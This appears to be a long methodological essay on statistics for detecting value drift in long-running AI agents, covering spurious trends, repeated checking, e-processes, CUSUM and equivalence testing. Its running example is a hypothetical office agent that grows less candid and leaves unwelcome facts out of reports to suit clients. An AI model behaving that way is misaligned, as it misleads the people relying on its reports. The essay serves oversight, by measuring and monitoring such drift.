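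Paleontologists face the same problem. They describe a fossil series by the mean of its steps, which measures direction, and the variance of its steps, which measures volatility. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on human evolution, points out that small steps with a consistent bias produce directional change, while large steps that cancel out do not. Course slides from the Paleontological Society classify 5 percent of 251 fossil series as directional change, 49 percent as random walks and 46 percent as stasis. Some of these series had only six samples, which may be too few to reveal a weak direction.

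A drift of 5 points over 200 sessions has a mean step of only 0.025 points, a twelfth of the typical random step in the example. Even with perfect measurement, a test on one such run would detect the drift only about 22 percent of the time. Adding checkpoints within the run wouldn't help, because the best estimate of the mean step depends only on where the run started and ended. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, likewise finds that the mean step is often easy to estimate except when it is small compared with the step variance. The step variance is extremely hard to estimate when measurements are noisy. In the office experiment, random wandering between checkpoints 20 sessions apart would contribute only about a tenth of the variance in the observed changes, and sampling noise would contribute the rest.

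### Why one wandering run looks like a trend

Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitted straight lines to random walks that had no trend. The lines explained about 44 percent of the variation on average, however long the series was. Ordinary significance tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend, and a standard correction for correlation between successive errors only partly reduced the bias. An apparently significant relationship where none exists is called a spurious regression.

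The cause is temporal pseudoreplication. The usual test treats deviations from the line as independent, but each point on a random walk starts from the one before. With 11 perfectly measured points, a line that explains 44 percent of the variation has a t-statistic of about 2.7, above the threshold of 2.3. With a measurement after every session, the same fit would give about 12.5. Phillips and Durlauf (1988) developed the theory of such false trends in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*; earlier work had relied mostly on simulation. Ventosa-Santaulària (2009) explains in the review *Spurious Regression* that the t-statistic also grows with the square root of the series length when one random walk is regressed on another, independent one, so a false finding becomes almost certain with enough data.

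In the office experiment, sampling noise would hide some of the wandering. With ten checkpoints after day one and steps of 0.3 points, a rough calculation gives a false trend in about a quarter of runs, instead of the intended 5 percent. Collecting more answers per checkpoint would raise that rate, because it would reduce the noise that hides the wandering.

A statistically significant trend line can still accurately describe how one agent changed. If the agent has become less candid and stays that way, it has drifted. But the line doesn't show that the agent will continue in the same direction or that similar agents will follow it. To test for a shared trend, experimenters can calculate one slope per run and test whether the average slope differs between the arms. The variation in slopes between runs then includes the effect of wandering.

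The same error can make unrelated changes look connected. Ventosa-Santaulària describes how the statistician Udny Yule shuffled playing cards to produce independent series. When he summed each series into a random walk, the correlations between the walks were often close to one. So if an office agent's candour falls while the number of client complaints in its notes rises, a strong correlation within that single run is weak evidence that the complaints caused the fall.

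### Evidence for settling at a new level

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift in long conversations tends to level off. The researchers had models rewrite a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while new instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. In another test, models played customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn, the researchers measured how far the model's probabilities for the next words differed from those of the reference model, GPT-4.1. The difference fluctuated around one level instead of growing steadily.

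To find that level, they regressed the change from one turn to the next on the current difference *D*:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise

If *b* is negative, large differences tend to shrink, and the estimated equilibrium is −*a*/*b*. Reminding Llama-3.1-8B of its goal lowered its estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6. For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimate rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

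A negative *b* is weaker evidence of settling than it appears. If *D* were independent noise around a constant level, *b* would be about −1. Without reminders, the estimates were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B, so these models may have been at their usual level from the start. Even a random walk tends to produce a negative *b* in a short series. The textbook chapter *Nonstationarity I* gives the average estimate of 1 + *b* as about 1 − 5.3/*T* for a random walk with *T* observations. With eight observations, *b* would average about −0.66, though the formula is rough for such a short series. The estimate for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, −2.44, would imply that deviations from the equilibrium grow from turn to turn.

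The results are still a reason not to assume that drift must accumulate. But they cover only eight to ten turns and measure distance from another model rather than values, so they can't show how an agent would behave after 200 sessions.

A straight line can also misrepresent an agent whose score drops and then levels off. Suppose the office agent's score falls by 5 points in the first 40 sessions and then stays at 75 percent. With checkpoints every 20 sessions, a line forced through the starting score gives a change of −7.1 points over the run, while a line with a free starting point gives −3.2. The difference between the arms at session 200 gives the correct 5 points on average. To check whether a decline is continuing, the experimenters can compare the arms' changes between sessions 100 and 200. With a steady trend, those changes would differ by 2.5 points, and detecting that difference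 from the two checkpoints would take about 51 runs per arm.

### When agents drift in different directions

Average candour can stay at 80 percent while agents drift apart, for example if some clients dislike bad news and others demand it. In a related result, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* reports that few simulated personas individually counted as drifting, but the distribution of values across the population was distorted. Many personas with moderate values moved towards traditional and survival-oriented positions.

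To test whether one arm has spread out more than the other, the experimenters can compare the variances of the run scores. If *R* is the true ratio of the variances, the number of runs per arm for 80 percent power is approximately

*n* = 1 + 4 × 2.8² / (ln *R*)²

Suppose the between-run standard deviation is 4 points in the control arm and 6 in the treated arm. Adding the sampling variance of 8 squared points gives total variances of 24 and 44, so *R* is 1.83 and the experimenters need about 87 runs per arm. If the treated arm's standard deviation were 5 points instead of 6, they would need about 310 runs per arm.

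These numbers are high because a spread is harder to estimate than an average. With 16 runs, the standard deviation has a relative error of about 18 percent, and a comparison of two arms has one of about 26 percent. Sampling noise also dilutes the difference, so when the real spread rises from 4 to 6 points, the standard deviation of the scores rises only from 4.9 to 6.6. Extra answers are therefore more useful here than in a comparison of averages. With unlimited answers, the experimenters would need 49 runs per arm instead of 87.

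Showing that identical agents have diverged at all takes far fewer runs. Experimenters can measure the sampling noise separately by giving the battery repeatedly to forks of the same agent. If the between-run standard deviation is 4 points, a one-sided test in a single arm then needs only about 11 runs. Researchers can't copy human participants, so they must estimate the noise from the same few measurements they use to track change. *LIFESPAN*, a program for planning such studies, estimates that 250 participants measured three times over four years give close to 80 percent power to detect differences in how fast elderly people's memory changes. But a test in one arm can't show why the agents diverged, because any agents that write notes may diverge.

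The formula for comparing two arms assumes normally distributed scores, and one unusual run can inflate an arm's variance. The Brown–Forsythe test is less sensitive to non-normal scores and outliers because it compares how far the runs in each arm lie from that arm's median.

If the experimenters can predict what makes agents drift in different directions, they can compare group averages instead. Suppose agents whose clients dislike bad news fall to 75 percent and those whose clients demand it rise to 85, while runs within each group vary as before. Detecting the extra spread relative to the control arm would take about 63 runs per arm, whereas comparing the two groups' averages would take about 5 runs per group, even after allowing for the t-test. The experimenters must choose the groups before seeing the scores, because among enough details of the agents' histories, some will separate high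 scores from low ones by chance.

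## Checking a long experiment repeatedly

The sample sizes calculated earlier assume a single analysis after session 200. But the experimenters will probably look at the results at every checkpoint, to avoid paying for another 140 sessions if an agent has clearly changed by session 60. If they run an ordinary test each time and stop at the first significant result, a stable agent has ten chances to produce a false positive. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and it is common. *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* (Sanborn and Hills) cites a survey in which 58 percent of researchers admitted to collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant.

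### How fast false alarms accumulate

Sanborn and Hills also reproduce false positive rates that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published in 1969. The rates apply when data arrive in equal batches and the experimenter tests everything collected so far at the 5 percent level after each batch. The last column gives the stricter level for each test that brings the overall rate back to 5 percent.

| Looks | Overall false-alarm rate | Corrected level per look |
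| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.8% |

Ten independent tests would give a false alarm 40 percent of the time. Repeated checks of one experiment have a lower rate because each test reuses all the earlier data, but the rate rises with every check, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is certain. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guideline for reporting medical trials, gives about 19 percent for five checks, but in the 1969 table that is the rate for ten. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives lower rates for yes-or-no outcomes in very small samples. The table assumes normally distributed data, but its figures are close enough with 200 answers per checkpoint.

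The office experimenters could easily get more false alarms than the table shows. Suppose they compare each checkpoint's 200 answers with the 200 from day one and report drift if the difference exceeds 7.8 points. These comparisons share only the day-one answers, so they are closer to independent, and ten of them produce at least one false alarm in about 29 percent of stable agents. Li's repeated z-test was more extreme, with false alarms in 75 percent of unchanged streams.

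### Dividing the error rate among planned looks

Medical trials usually handle repeated checking by fixing the number of looks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, describes the main rules. Pocock's rule uses the same significance level at every look. With ten looks, it requires a difference of 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is very strict at first and relaxes later. With five looks, its significance levels are 0.0005, 0.13, 0.85, 2.28 and 4.17 percent.

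The O'Brien–Fleming rule suits slow drift, which is largest at the end, but it is a poor choice for catching a sudden early change. Suppose the office agent's candour falls from 80 to 75 percent, by half a percentage point at each checkpoint. If the experimenters test all the answers collected so far after every second checkpoint, the fifth and final test alone has about 84 percent power, provided the answers are independent and the starting rate of 80 percent is known exactly.

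Planning more looks at the data increases the maximum sample size. In an example in the chapter, a trial with one analysis needs 168 patients, while under Pocock's rule the maximum rises to 200 with five looks and 220 with ten. Trials that stop early also overestimate the effect. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations, the average estimate among significant trials was 0.53. Drift experimenters can avoid this overestimate more easily than doctors can. After an alarm, they can fork the agent, collect new answers from the forks and estimate the drift from those answers alone.

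These rules normally require a fixed number of looks. A variant called alpha spending instead sets how much of the 5 percent false-positive risk the experimenters may have used by each point, but it still requires a planned end, which monitoring of an agent in ordinary use may not have.

### An e-process worked by hand

An e-process, the running measure of evidence in Li's monitor, needs no planned end. For the office agent, the hypothesis of no change is that it still gives at least 80 percent candid answers, and the alternative is that it gives 75 percent. The evidence starts at 1. Each new answer multiplies it by the probability of that answer at 75 percent, divided by its probability at 80 percent:

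- If the agent tells the user the unwelcome fact, multiply by 0.75/0.80 = 0.9375.
- If it doesn't, multiply by 0.25/0.20 = 1.25.

The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 20. If 160 of the first 200 answers are candid, the evidence falls to 0.9375¹⁶⁰ × 1.25⁴⁰ = 0.25. If only 150 are candid, it rises to 4.4. A second checkpoint with 150 candid answers out of 200 raises it to 19.2, and one more answer that leaves out the fact sets off the alarm.

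For an agent that really is at 80 percent, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1

The evidence therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It goes up and down, but no rule for when to stop can make its expected value exceed 1. Suppose the experimenters stop as soon as it reaches 20, and this happens with probability *p*. The expected value at that point is at least 20*p*, and since it can't exceed 1, *p* is at most 5 percent. This is Ville's inequality:

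P(the evidence ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

The 5 percent limit allows optional stopping because it covers the chance of a false alarm at any point in the experiment. The experimenters can check the results after every answer, extend the run because the evidence is promising, or give up early, and the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5 percent.

Sanborn and Hills warn that the corresponding bound for Bayesian tests can fail when the true hypothesis covers a range of values. The office test avoids this problem because the average multiplier is below 1 at any rate above 80 percent (0.984 at 85 percent), so the bound holds for every agent that is at least as candid as before. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to test whether an AI system's accuracy is below a target.

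After a full 5-point drop, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

*γ* = 0.75 ln 0.9375 + 0.25 ln 1.25 = 0.00738

per answer. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives the expected time to an alarm as approximately ln(1/*α*)/*γ*, which here is 3.00/0.00738, or about 406 answers. A fixed one-sided test with 80 percent power needs 418. The two figures are close, but they measure different things. After 418 answers, the e-process will have raised the alarm for only about 65 percent of such agents, and it takes about 600 answers to reach 80 percent. In return, some alarms come much earlier, and an agent that stays at 75 percent will eventually set it off.

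An alarm is evidence that candour has fallen, but not that it has fallen to exactly 75 percent. To estimate the rate, experimenters can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a 95 percent chance of all containing the true rate. They can build one by running a separate e-process against every possible rate and keeping the rates against which the evidence has never reached 20. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After 2,000 answers, an ordinary interval extends about 1.8 percentage points to either side, while a standard confidence sequence tuned for that sample size extends about 2.7.

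### Late and gradual changes

The fair game can delay detection when an agent changes after a stable period. The average multiplier for a stable agent is 1, but a few rare large gains keep that average up, and the evidence usually shrinks. Each checkpoint at exactly 80 percent leaves about a quarter of the previous evidence, so after five the evidence is about 0.0009. If the agent then suddenly drops to 75 percent, the e-process needs about 1,350 more answers, instead of the 406 it would need if the evidence had not shrunk, and only 1,000 remain before session 200.

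A gradual decline causes a similar delay even if it begins on day one, because this e-process gains evidence only when candour is below about 77.6 percent. In the straight-line decline, the first four checkpoints reduce the evidence even though the agent is already drifting. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) illustrates the general problem with a badly matched detector. Its score kept falling after the change, which made the delay very long.

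One remedy is to test for a smaller drop than the one that matters. Against an alternative of 77.5 percent, the multipliers are 0.96875 and 1.125, so a stable checkpoint reduces the accumulated evidence by less. An immediate 5-point drop then takes about 530 answers to detect instead of 406, but a drop after five stable checkpoints takes about 860 instead of 1,350. Experimenters who don't want to choose a single alternative can average e-processes for several, since the average is also an e-process. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes the same approach for detectors when the size of the change is unknown.

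### Detectors that start again

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, prevents the loss of evidence by never letting the total fall below a floor. For a decline, the version in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) is

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *μ*₀ − *x*ᵢ − *k*)

where *μ*₀ is the normal level, *x*ᵢ the new score and *k* an allowance for small fluctuations, often half a standard deviation. The alarm threshold is commonly four standard deviations. As *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains, the floor at zero keeps the total near zero until something changes. Fremdt (2013), in *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure*, shows that this gives CUSUM an advantage over ordinary running totals when the change comes late.

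For checkpoint scores with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the allowance is 1.4 and the threshold 11.3. If every score matches the true rate, a sudden 5-point drop adds 3.6 to the CUSUM total at each checkpoint and triggers the alarm at the fourth. The gradual decline adds nothing at the first two checkpoints and triggers the alarm only at the tenth, when the agent has lost the full 5 points. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) notes that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms, but that result is for a sudden change between two known distributions.

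Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend the idea to cases where nobody knows the exact distribution. An e-detector starts a new e-process at every possible time of change and combines them all. If *L* is the multiplier from the latest data, there are two simple versions:

*M*ₜ = *L*ₜ × max(*M*ₜ₋₁, 1) (CUSUM)

*M*ₜ = *L*ₜ × (*M*ₜ₋₁ + 1) (Shiryaev–Roberts)

The first keeps the largest of the e-processes, and the second adds them up. With the same threshold, the sum never crosses later than the maximum, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when a tighter threshold for the maximum is hard to calculate.

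An e-detector gives a weaker guarantee than Ville's inequality does. Raising an alarm when the e-detector reaches 1/*α* ensures only that the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least 1/*α* steps. If the office experimenters start a new e-process at each checkpoint and set the threshold at 20, a stable agent will run for an average of at least 20 checkpoints before a false alarm, but the chance of one within the first ten could be as high as 50 percent. If they start a new e-process with every answer, the same threshold guarantees an average of only 20 answers before a false alarm.

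Restarts can also have a lifetime guarantee, which limits the chance that a stable agent ever sets off an alarm. To get this guarantee, the experimenters divide the initial stake of 1 among the starting points, so with ten checkpoints each new e-process starts at 0.1. The table shows the gradual decline again, assuming that the observed rate at each checkpoint equals the true rate and using 75 percent as the alternative.

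| Session | Candid answers of 200 | Single e-process | Sum of restarts | Restarts sharing one stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 159 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 80 | 156 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 120 | 154 | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.90 |
| 160 | 152 | 0.43 | 30 | 3.2 |
| 180 | 151 | 1.4 | 101 | 10 |
| 200 | 150 | 6.2 | 445 | 44 |

The single e-process never reaches 20. The sum of restarts passes 20 at session 160, but it has only the weaker guarantee. The restarts that share one stake reach 20 at session 200 and keep the lifetime false-alarm rate at 5 percent. A single e-process aimed at 77.5 percent does better on this decline, reaching 30 at session 180.

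An experiment with a planned end can use a lifetime guarantee, because its report will make one claim about whether the agent drifted. In a deployment with no planned end, the same guarantee slows detection because the stake has to cover unlimited restarts. For example, restart *j* could get a share of 6/(π²*j*²), which is how *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) divides its error budget among segments. An e-process that starts at checkpoint 100 then has such a small stake that it needs about 1,700 answers to detect a 5-point drop. Shin and colleagues note that this delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. People who run a deployed agent may prefer to accept a false alarm every few years and react faster.

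### A run that was low from the start

Ville's inequality limits false alarms for an agent only if the no-change hypothesis is true of that agent. Suppose the 80 percent baseline comes from earlier agents, and the agent under test has given 76 percent candid answers since its first session because of the kind of client it serves. It hasn't drifted, but the evidence for drift still grows and typically reaches 20 after about 670 answers. If stable agents' rates have a standard deviation of 4 points around 80 percent, more than a quarter of them are below 77.6 percent, the rate below which the evidence grows. Nearly all of these agents will eventually cause a false alarm, and collecting more answers makes that happen sooner.

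One fix is to measure each agent's own baseline, but that measurement also has error. If the experimenters estimate the baseline from 200 answers and treat it as exact, about 19 percent of stable agents will have a baseline overestimated by enough that the evidence of drift tends to grow. With 2,000 baseline answers, this falls to about 0.3 percent. Li's monitor for product quality allows for the error by testing only whether the score has fallen more than 0.05 below its baseline on a scale from 0 to 1. For the office agent, an equivalent margin of 5 points would completely hide the smallest drift of interest.

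*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares each new observation with the average of a calibration set collected before monitoring. The paper proves that the method controls the average run length as the calibration set grows, and 30 calibration cases were enough in its experiments. But 30 answers would measure the office agent's candour with a standard error of 7.3 points, so they could hardly support a claim about a 5-point change.

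The experimenters can avoid estimating the baseline if they saved a day-one snapshot. For each answer from the current agent, they collect one from a fork of the snapshot on the same day. Let *D* be 1 if only the snapshot is candid, −1 if only the current agent is, and 0 otherwise. Each pair multiplies the evidence by 1 + *λD*, where *λ* is a bet they fix before seeing the pair. If the agent hasn't become less candid, *D* averages zero or less, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. As with a fresh control, changes in the model service or the judge cancel out if they affect both answers equally. With the best bet, *λ* = 0.14, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 840 pairs, or roughly four times as many answers as before.

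### Combining evidence over runs

All these alarms concern one agent. To make a claim about agents with this set-up, the experimenters have to treat each run as one observation, as in the earlier sample-size calculations. They can update the e-process with each run's final score when the run finishes, and stop launching runs once the evidence is sufficient. If the scores are normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 4.9 points, detecting an average decline of 5 points takes about six runs.

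An experiment may also test whether any of several agents has drifted. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) computes an e-process for each data stream and studies three ways to combine them. Multiplying them works best when many streams have changed, and averaging them works best when only a few have. The third method, a Bonferroni correction, takes the largest e-process and raises the threshold in proportion to the number of streams.

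If five office agents, each tested against its own known baseline, all drop by 5 points, the product of their evidence reaches 20 after about 80 answers from each. If only one drops, the four stable agents lower the product faster than the fifth raises it, so the product will usually never reach 20. The average reaches 20 once the drifting agent's evidence reaches 100, after about 620 answers. Bonferroni's method also requires one agent's evidence to reach 100, so it can't be faster than the average.

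Bharti and colleagues also construct a test that balances the strengths of the product and the average. One way is to average the two, so that it is enough for either to reach 40. The office experimenters would then need about 100 answers per agent if all five had drifted and about 720 if one had. The average is valid however the agents' results depend on one another, but the product is valid only if the results are independent, a condition that a silent update at a shared provider would violate.

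### Audits of AI systems and leaderboards

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues used e-processes to audit a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across categories. Their automated auditor chose each case based on earlier results and looked for a group of cases with accuracy below 83 percent. The auditor learned to sample the weak categories. Among the adaptive tests, the version that combined restarts with a continually updated alternative needed the fewest cases.

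Some verdicts in the audit experiments took as few as 20 cases, which is plausible because the failures were large. By the formula used for the office agent, detecting 58 percent accuracy against a target of 83 percent takes about 17 answers, while detecting a drop from 80 to 75 percent takes about 406. The audit looks for weak spots in a fixed system rather than for change over time. A system can pass because the auditor searched badly, and the less adaptive auditors in these experiments often passed flawed systems.

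A small number of queries is also enough to detect some changes in the model behind a service. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) simulated a gateway that secretly sent 30 percent of requests to a different model. An e-process detected a model of another size from the same family after about 28 queries on average, and an unrelated model after about 68. Its false-alarm rate was 0.45 percent, compared with 2.35 percent for a classical sequential test. The e-process almost never detected a change in temperature alone within 200 queries, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing changed.

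In Li's comparison on anchor scores, an e-process also outperformed Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, even though Li had calibrated Page–Hinkley on 60 unchanged streams. The e-process detected the new, more lenient judge in 97 percent of runs on assistant replies and 83 percent on summaries, compared with 8 and 40 percent for Page–Hinkley. This result covers one tuning of one classical detector, so it doesn't show that CUSUM methods generally miss small changes.

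Leaderboards, which rank models by their benchmark scores, have the same problem with repeated checking because their operators keep updating them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models repeatedly on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 9 of 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking over 20 runs, always because of three closely matched models. Their method established which model was better in 41 of 45 pairs after two runs.

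Gao and colleagues found that e-processes which treat every answer as independent can falsely declare one model better when the answers come from the same conversation. They instead divide the benchmark into blocks so that answers in different blocks are independent, and update the evidence only after a complete run. If they can't justify such a division, they treat the whole run as one block. They add that different random seeds don't make runs independent if the runs share a provider's state, a cache or a source of randomness in the judge.

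The office battery's 50 scenarios differ in difficulty, so if the awkward ones come first, a stable agent may look less candid halfway through. For this battery too, the experimenters should therefore update the e-process only after a complete run, although this means they can't stop partway through one.

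## Showing that values stayed stable

A long experiment that ends without an alarm does not by itself show that the agents' values stayed stable, because the study may have been too small to detect a change. With five runs per arm, the office experimenters would miss a true 5-point drop in candour about 64 percent of the time, and with two runs per arm about 82 percent of the time. If "no significant drift" counted as stability, the studies least able to detect drift would report stability most often. Patra and Jha (2026) warn against this reading in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice. They advise researchers who want to claim that an effect is negligible to decide in advance what is too small to matter and then use an equivalence test.

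### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that candour has changed by at least a stated margin, and the data have to rule that out. For the office agent, the margin is the smallest drift of interest, 5 points. The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST:

1. Test whether the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more.
2. Test whether they rule out a rise of 5 points or more.
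3. Claim stability only if both tests succeed at the 5 percent level.

This is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval (1.645 standard errors to either side) lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent chance of error on its own side. Candour can't have both fallen and risen by 5 points, so the chance of wrongly claiming stability is still at most 5 percent.

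These invented results compare the two arms of the office experiment:

| Runs per arm | Observed difference | 90 percent interval | Significant drift? | Stable within 5 points? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −1 | −6.1 to 4.1 | No | Not shown |
| 17 | −1 | −3.8 to 1.8 | No | Yes |
| 17 | −5 | −7.8 to −2.2 | Yes | Not shown |
| 103 | −2 | −3.1 to −0.9 | Yes | Yes |

With five runs per arm, the interval is so wide that even an observed difference of zero would not establish stability. In the last row, the agents almost certainly drifted, but by less than the amount the experimenters had said would matter.

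If there is no true drift, the number of runs per arm for 80 percent power is

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × *V* / *m*²

where *V* is the variance of a run's final score, 0.0024 as before, and *m* is the margin. The 1.282 replaces the 0.84 of an ordinary power calculation because either test can fail, so each may fail only 10 percent of the time. A margin of 5 points requires 17 runs per arm, 3 points 46, and 2 points 103. If the agents have really drifted by 2 points, showing that the drift is below 5 takes 33 runs per arm instead of 17, because the truth is closer to the margin.

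These tests concern the average across agents. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, about 21 percent of agents would move by more than 5 points even if the average did not move. To show that one agent has stayed stable, the experimenters need about 1,100 independent answers from forks of its day-one state and about 1,100 from forks of its current state.

### Choosing a margin for a value

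Patra and Jha use the example of a school district considering a reading app. Before the study, the district decides that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost of licences and teachers' time. A margin for candour can't be based on costs like these, but there are at least three other ways to argue for one.

One way to set the margin is to multiply the harm per decision by the number of decisions. Suppose a company's agents come across 20,000 unwelcome facts a year, and each one they leave out costs a client $50 on average. A 5-point drop in candour means 1,000 more omissions and $50,000 in losses. If the company would accept at most $10,000, the margin is 1 point. However, an average can hide rare disasters, since one unreported safety fault may do more damage than a thousand unreported delays. The margin also shrinks as use grows. With ten times as many facts,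 it would be 0.1 points, and the experimenters would need about 41,000 runs per arm.

Another approach is to base the margin on the smallest change that affected people would notice. Experimenters could measure this by showing users sets of reports from agents with different rates of candour. However, people are bad at noticing slow changes, and they can't easily notice a fact that a report leaves out. Someone who reads 20 reports, each of which should disclose one unwelcome fact, would see about 16 candid ones from the original agent and 15 from an agent that had drifted by 5 percentage points. A margin set this way could therefore permit a lot of harm.

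The experimenters could also base the margin on the ordinary variation between model versions. If a routine update typically changes candour by 3 points and users accept this, they could set the margin at 3 points. But users may accept updates because they don't know about the change, or because the new version is better in other ways. This approach also gives the widest margin to the provider whose models change most between versions.

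The harm calculation is the best starting point because it is the only one of these arguments based on how the change affects people. Experimenters can test for rare but serious harms in separate scenarios with a stricter margin. If the resulting margin is too small to test, they can still report the interval, but they shouldn't widen the margin just so the study can pass.

### Margins in recent studies

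Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions. They use "drift" to mean distance from an expert's reference answer, not change over time, but their equivalence testing is a useful example. Eight models had average deviations between 77.6 and 80.5 percent, and ordinary tests found no significant differences between them. The researchers then tested all 28 pairs of these models for equivalence with a margin of 5 points, and chose margins of 3 and 7 points as checks. All 28 pairs passed at 5 points and 24 passed at 3. The 7-point check could add no information, because any pair that passes at 5 also passes at 7.

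They justify the 5-point margin by comparing it with the gap between these eight models and the two best ones, which they put at 30 to 48 points depending on the subject, although their own results show a gap of only 19.2 points in professional knowledge. The comparison shows that 5 points is small next to a very large difference, but not that a 5-point difference is harmless. The argument also relies on the study's results, so it can't have been the reason for a margin they fixed before they had the data.

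The result also depends on the choice of test. The paper describes an unpaired test, which treats the two models' scores as separate samples. Based on the published figures, that test would give an interval of about 0.6 to 5.2 points for the difference between Llama and Qwen, which extends just outside the margin. A paired test, which compares the models question by question, would give roughly 2 to 4 points, because the two models did well and badly on much the same questions. The reported passes are therefore more consistent with a paired test.

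Claims of equivalence are common for compressed models, which store their parameters at lower precision to save memory and computation. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that compression had left a model's performance practically unchanged. Ten included only a verbal description of the loss, such as "negligible", and six included a measured result. None came with a margin stated in advance or with the answer-by-answer data for the tasks in question, which outsiders would need to test for equivalence themselves.

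Singh also applied a 2-point margin to 1,707 public comparisons between compressed and original models:

| Comparisons | Equivalent within 2 points | Significantly different | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,398 with community versions of 2023-era models | 4.9% | 26.5% | 69.2% |
| 309 with newer models from one vendor | 17.2% | 6.1% | 77.7% |

Significant differences were much less common in the newer models, but most comparisons still couldn't show equivalence. In most cases, a nonsignificant result was therefore not enough evidence to conclude that nothing had changed.

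Singh's recommended sample sizes are somewhat too small. The formula uses 0.84 where it should use 1.282, which gives about 60 percent power instead of the stated 80 when there is no true difference. Correcting this raises the requirement for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 2,164 questions to about 3,000.

Singh also found that average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, which a test of averages would miss. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17 percent from wrong to right. An office agent could stop reporting cost overruns, start reporting minor delays, and still score 80 percent. The experimenters should also compare candour scenario by scenario, and check whether the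 differences are larger than those between repeated answers from an unchanged agent.

Some studies report a bound instead of testing against a margin. Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of AI judges and gave both versions the same facts about each research proposal. This changed the gap between the versions' scores by 0.060 standard deviations, and equivalence testing excluded effects of 0.143 or more. That bound is the far end of the 90 percent interval. It is a useful measure of precision, but it can't replace a margin fixed in advance because it is calculated from the data. Every study passes at some margin, so researchers with very noisy data could exclude only effects above a whole standard deviation and still claim success.

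Hagar's houseplant placebo, which had no detectable effect on the sources that six models cited, is a good case to try this on. The 95 percent intervals for how often the models cited particular left, centre and right publishers extend as far as −7.3, −7.3 and +7.0 points. At 90 percent, the widest interval extends to 6.6 points from zero, so the placebo passes a 7-point margin for all three kinds of publisher, but it fails a 5-point margin for all three. For citations of articles with false or conspiratorial claims, the 90 percent interval extends only about 2.5 points to either side, so the placebo passes at 5 points. Hagar didn't set a margin, and anyone who chose 7 points for the publishers now would already know that the placebo passes.

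### A margin needs a horizon

Suppose the office experiment shows stability within 5 points after 200 sessions, and the true drift is 2 points. If the agents continue at the same rate, they will have drifted 5 points by session 500 and 20 by session 2,000. The drift might level off, but the first 200 sessions aren't enough to tell. For slow drift, the margin should therefore be a rate with a stated horizon, such as "no more than 5 points over 2,000 sessions". A sensible horizon is the time the agent will work before someone resets its memory.

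If values drift at a steady rate, a change of 5 points over 2,000 sessions is 0.5 points over 200. Ruling out a change that small with 200-session runs would take about 1,645 runs (329,000 sessions) per arm, and the conclusion would still assume a steady rate. Running the agents for the full 2,000 sessions avoids that assumption and may require fewer sessions in total. If the spread between runs stays at 4 points, 17 runs (34,000 sessions) per arm are enough. If the agents' values change randomly over time, the spread grows and each arm needs about 116 runs (232,000 sessions).

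When neither option is feasible, researchers can limit the claim to "stable within 5 points up to session 200" and extend it as new measurements arrive. Because this involves repeated checks, they should use a confidence sequence and claim stability only when the whole interval is inside the margin.

### Small steps that add up

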